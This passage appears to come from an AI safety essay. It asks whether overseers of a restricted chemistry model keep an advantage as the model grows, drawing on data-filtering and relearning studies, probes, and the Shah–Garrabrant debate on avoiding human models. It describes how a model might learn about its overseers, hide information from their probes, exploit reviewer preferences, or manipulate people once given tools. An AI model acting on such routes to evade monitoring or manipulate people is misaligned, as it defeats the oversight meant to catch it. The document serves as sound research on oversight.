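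Choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. If the distances between items leave 24 possible matchings, as with the twelve evenly spaced hues, identifying the right one takes about 4.6 bits. A first anchor provides 3.6 of those bits and a second provides the last one. So if the model lacks only anchors, the overseer's advantage is small, and a couple of labelled compounds in a database of millions might eliminate it.

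The model needs far more information if it must first build a human-side space. If a useful space describes 1,000 human concepts with ten numbers each, and each number needs three bits of precision, specifying the space takes 30,000 bits. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the model must work out | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of 24 equally good matchings is right | 4.6 |
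| How to match 12 items without any distances | 29 |
| How to match 1,000 items without any distances | about 8,500 |
| A rough space of 1,000 concepts | 30,000 |

An independent clue that favours the truth by a factor of 1.1 provides about 0.14 bits. It would take roughly 33 such clues to supply 4.6 bits and about 218,000 to supply 30,000 bits.

A training set of 100 million structures would supply that much information about human concepts if each structure carried an average of only 0.0003 bits. The real safeguard with the isolated model is that chemical data carry almost no information about most of the 1,000 concepts. The model would learn very little about trust or embarrassment from a million more clues about which compounds chemists like to make.

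### Gradual or sudden change

Traces might have no visible effect until they reach a certain share of the data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts language models memorised. A model with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of its data. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. Longer training barely helped below that threshold. At 20 per cent, the model remembered almost none of the biographies even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

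Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A well-trained model uses its capacity where it reduces the average error most, so it learns rare facts only once it is large enough to have learned the more valuable common patterns. If the error on the main data falls in proportion to M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, the benefit of each extra unit of capacity falls in proportion to M^(−(α+1)). The share of the training data that facts must make up to be worth learning falls at about the same rate. Gu and colleagues found a relationship of this form for both the invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia.

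Whether a model learns from traces of people can depend on its size. Suppose α is 0.3, a small chemistry model learns nothing from anything rarer than 1 part in 1,000 of its data, and traces of people make up 1 part in 100,000. For a model ten times larger, the threshold would be about 1 in 20,000, so the traces would still have no effect. For a model a hundred times larger, it would be about 1 in 400,000, and the model would learn from them. Overseers who had tested only the two smaller models would have had no warning of this change.

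The change may be less sudden than it was with the biographies. Their facts were random, so learning one person's birthplace did not help with anything else, whereas traces of people would overlap with each other and with the chemistry. Different traces would also have different thresholds, so the model's knowledge of people would probably grow in many small jumps, some of them where the overseers were not checking. Finding a map can have a threshold too, as it did for vec2vec.

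### What a more capable model can do

A better search algorithm helps if the data contain an asymmetry for it to find. Xu and Kanan tested both an artificial ring of hues and people's judgements of how similar nine hues look. The judgements were not perfectly symmetric: rotating the hues distorted the distances by 0.26 on their measure, compared with at most 0.003 in the idealised geometry. Increasing the number of restarts from 5 to 320 raised the share of completely correct matchings from 62 to 100 per cent for the human judgements, but made almost no difference for the artificial ring.

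A stronger learner might also represent its inputs with less noise, which would make faint asymmetries easier to detect. But it could not break an exact symmetry or match its representations to a space it does not have. To get around the second limit, it would have to build a rough model of people from the data it has.

One way a model could start building a human-side space is from biology. If trained on genomes, brains and animal behaviour, it might conclude that social animals tend to protect their relatives and compete for status. But that space would be very general, and it would not show which errors a tired chemist overlooks.

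Economic data would be more revealing, because prices record what people will give up to get something. A chemistry model trained on the prices of compounds would have thousands of human judgements in numerical form. These records of human behaviour would violate premise 4 outright, not just leave a trace. Tools could violate it too, because software manuals and error messages contain human language, and a model that can act can test its guesses about how people respond.

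A capable model might also have a reason to look for such information. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant about whether to avoid human models. Shah thought a system restricted to science would be less risky if it were only somewhat smarter than people, because it would have too little information about them to deceive them. A much more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources and therefore learn about the outside world and its people, perhaps very quickly. Shah found the restricted approach much more frightening at that level. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever.

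### What filtering removes and what comes back

The best available evidence on how long a model stays ignorant of a subject comes from experiments that remove the subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing terms related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main phase of training. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject.

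The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, and further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Every safeguard they tested failed when further training was combined with such a passage.

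The models could use the passage because they could already read English. A leaked document would be useless to the chemistry model without further training, because that model could not read English. A mathematics model trained on written proofs would be much more able to use one, because it would already know some of the language people use to describe themselves.

Filtering seems at first to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about 1/30. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access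 Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

However, premise 4 depends on how much the restricted model knows, regardless of how much an unrestricted one would know, and both can increase together. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 without viral proteins and compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest models to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when models were trained on all the data and by 0.071 when viral proteins were excluded. The filtered models fell further behind, but they still improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones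 using only the permitted proteins.

Further training on permitted data also helped. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

How much a model can infer probably depends on how close the withheld subject is to the permitted ones. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. After 50 steps of training on related viruses, the model predicted a held-out species about as well as it predicted ordinary bacterial plasmids. Generalising to a different genus was much harder, and in one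 of two tests 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement. Human beliefs are much further from chemistry than one virus is from another, so the chemistry model should get less help from its permitted data than a model trained on human biology would.

Removing every document on a subject can still leave a model with other ways to learn about it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this precise. If developers draw the safe and harmful data independently and train only on the safe data, the model contains no information about the particular harmful samples they left out, but the safe data can still teach principles that help with the harmful task.

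The same paper gives a reason not to treat slow relearning as proof of ignorance. The researchers transformed some weights of the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* in a way that didn't change its behavior before further training. In their tests, it then relearned more slowly than the filtered model.

Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford likewise found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

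Rathi and Radford warn that the favourable trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn the targeted ability from the few samples the filter misses. Their models were too small to test this, and the largest model in any of these experiments had about 7 billion parameters. The results therefore support filtering for moderately sized models but are weak evidence about very capable systems.

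Restoring the knowledge can be cheap once somebody supplies the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins for less than 80 dollars of computing. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge during the original training, made that knowledge substantially slower to restore than filtering did. An isolated model cannot start its own retraining, so the immediate risk comes from outsiders with a copy of the model or from developers who add data carelessly. This protection would weaken if the model had tools to gather data and train other models.

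### When oversight teaches the model about its overseers

In the conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave a stronger reason for avoiding human models than those in the 2019 essay. Overseers may learn to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether it is thinking about people for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them. If a model should not be thinking about people at all, any sign that it is doing so is a warning.

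The overseers' own feedback could spoil this test. They might reward the chemistry model for its results, such as a predicted energy that matches a measured one, and these rewards need contain very little information about people. They might also reward it for reaching the result in a way they approve of, and Garrabrant argued that this kind of feedback gives the model more information about the people giving it. Shah had not fully appreciated this before, and came to agree. Using made-up figures, Shah suggested that feedback on reasoning might give a physics model ten times as much information about people, but give a sales model, which has to understand people anyway, only 1 per cent more.

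This kind of feedback can provide anchors. Suppose the overseers find a feature that seems to track which compounds people fear, and penalise the model whenever the feature is active. Each penalty links one of the model's internal states to a human reaction. The model still has no word for fear, but training has begun to shape it around what its overseers dislike. The penalties might also lead the model to carry the same information in a form that the overseers' tools miss, which would reduce their advantage.

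Overseers can read the feature without this drawback if nothing they learn from it affects the model. They could therefore reserve some probes for deciding whether to use a model, and never train against those probes. Discarding a model because of a bad reading would still pass on a little information if they used the result to choose its successor.

Avoiding feedback on reasoning also has a drawback. Garrabrant acknowledged that a model left to discover for itself how to reason may do so in ways people find alien, which would make it harder to read, especially if it developed concepts people lack. Shah preferred to let a model learn something about people in return for closer supervision, and thought this far more likely to work. Garrabrant was more doubtful that overseers could supervise such a model well enough.

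I think Garrabrant's approach is more attractive for the chemistry model, because measured energies provide plenty of feedback on results without human opinion. A system meant to do original research across many sciences would have fewer such measurements, so its developers would find it harder to give up feedback on its reasoning.

### What grows on the overseer's side

Overseers will also gain resources over time. They can add reference models, collect more pairs and use better language models to describe features. The same tools can help them keep traces out of the training data. Rathi and Radford used the features of an existing language model to label medical words, then trained a classifier that needs little compute on those labels to filter the rest of the data.

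They warn that as models grow, it becomes harder to find a labeller more capable than the model being trained. This should be less of a problem for a restricted model, because its overseers need a labeller that knows more about people than the model does. An ordinary language model will meet that standard even if it is worse at chemistry.

Overseers might also be able to detect when the model encounters human material. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a probe on a filtered model separated medical words from other words almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The filtered models were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. They probably represented that the medical words were unfamiliar, but not much of what the words meant. A similar signal in a restricted model could give overseers an early warning.

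Another possibility is to confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that can be deleted. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of their network for the subject they wanted to remove, trained that part on labelled examples, and then deleted it. Examples that the labelling had missed also tended to update the reserved part. Leakage into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues used a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters and got results close to those of filtering. Developers of a restricted model could use such a part to collect traces they had failed to find, but they would have to train on some human data, which is a drawback for a model meant to be ignorant of people.

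More pairs will bring diminishing returns. In the pooled experiment with photographs and captions, the first ten pairs reduced the error more than the next 990. Overseers who already have a thousand pairs would gain little from another thousand, while a model that had obtained a human-side space could gain a lot from its first ten. If both sides keep acquiring data, the overseers' lead in map quality will tend to shrink. Their more lasting advantage is that they can examine the model's internals and experiment on them.

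### A sealed predictor

The change in the overseer's advantage depends heavily on how developers train and use the model. The first case is a chemistry model that learns once from a fixed record of atomic positions, forces and energies, and then only predicts energies. It receives no text or feedback, and its developers do not retrain it on data that its predictions influenced.

Only the overseers can build a map here, because only they have both spaces. They also need far less data, since a few hundred labels may be enough for a useful probe, while the model would have to build a whole human-side space from faint traces. Their use of the map probably also matters more, because they can check the model's chemistry and look for signs that it represents people, whereas the model cannot test a guess about its readers or be rewarded for acting on one.

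So the overseer gains more in all three senses, though much of that gain comes from labels and white-box access and would exist without convergence. This judgement could change if developers added human biology or prices to the data, or made the model large enough to start learning from traces that had not affected it before.

### A model trained on feedback

If the model proposes compounds and training rewards the ones that reviewers accept, the model can learn to exploit the reviewers' preferences without a map between its space and a human-side one. The overseers are still the only party that can build such a map, but this advantage protects them less.

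The overseers may no longer need less data than the model. To discover that the model had learned to favour symmetrical molecules, they would need about as many decisions as the model needed to learn this. They would also need an independent measure of each compound's quality to tell better proposals from merely more appealing ones.

The model's gain could easily matter more, because a small bias in its favour would affect every compound it proposed and weaken the audit meant to catch bad ones. Laboratory tests could restore the overseers' advantage if rewards depended on the results rather than on the reviewers' impressions. If rewards depend on impressions, I expect the conclusion to fail in this third sense, even though it remains true in the first.

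### A model with tools or human text

A model that reads human text can learn human concepts directly, without matching two separately built spaces. It can then map its knowledge of chemistry to what people say about the subject, which only the overseers could do before. The overseers still start with better materials, including pairs they have checked and several reference models.

Overseers probably still need less new data than the restricted model does, but shared structure helps the model more because it has few reliable pairs. A few documents describing compounds the model already represents could connect a large part of its knowledge of chemistry to human concerns.

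Whether shared representations help the overseers or the model more depends on what the model can do. A model whose only tool returns the results of physics simulations is still close to the sealed predictor. With internet access, it can study people and test how they respond to its actions, and a single successful manipulation might matter more than thousands of correct readings by its overseers. However, training on human text should also make the model's concepts more like those of the reference models, and so easier to read. The overseers would then have a clearer view of a more dangerous model, but they could no longer rely on its ignorance for safety and would have to catch a bad plan in time.
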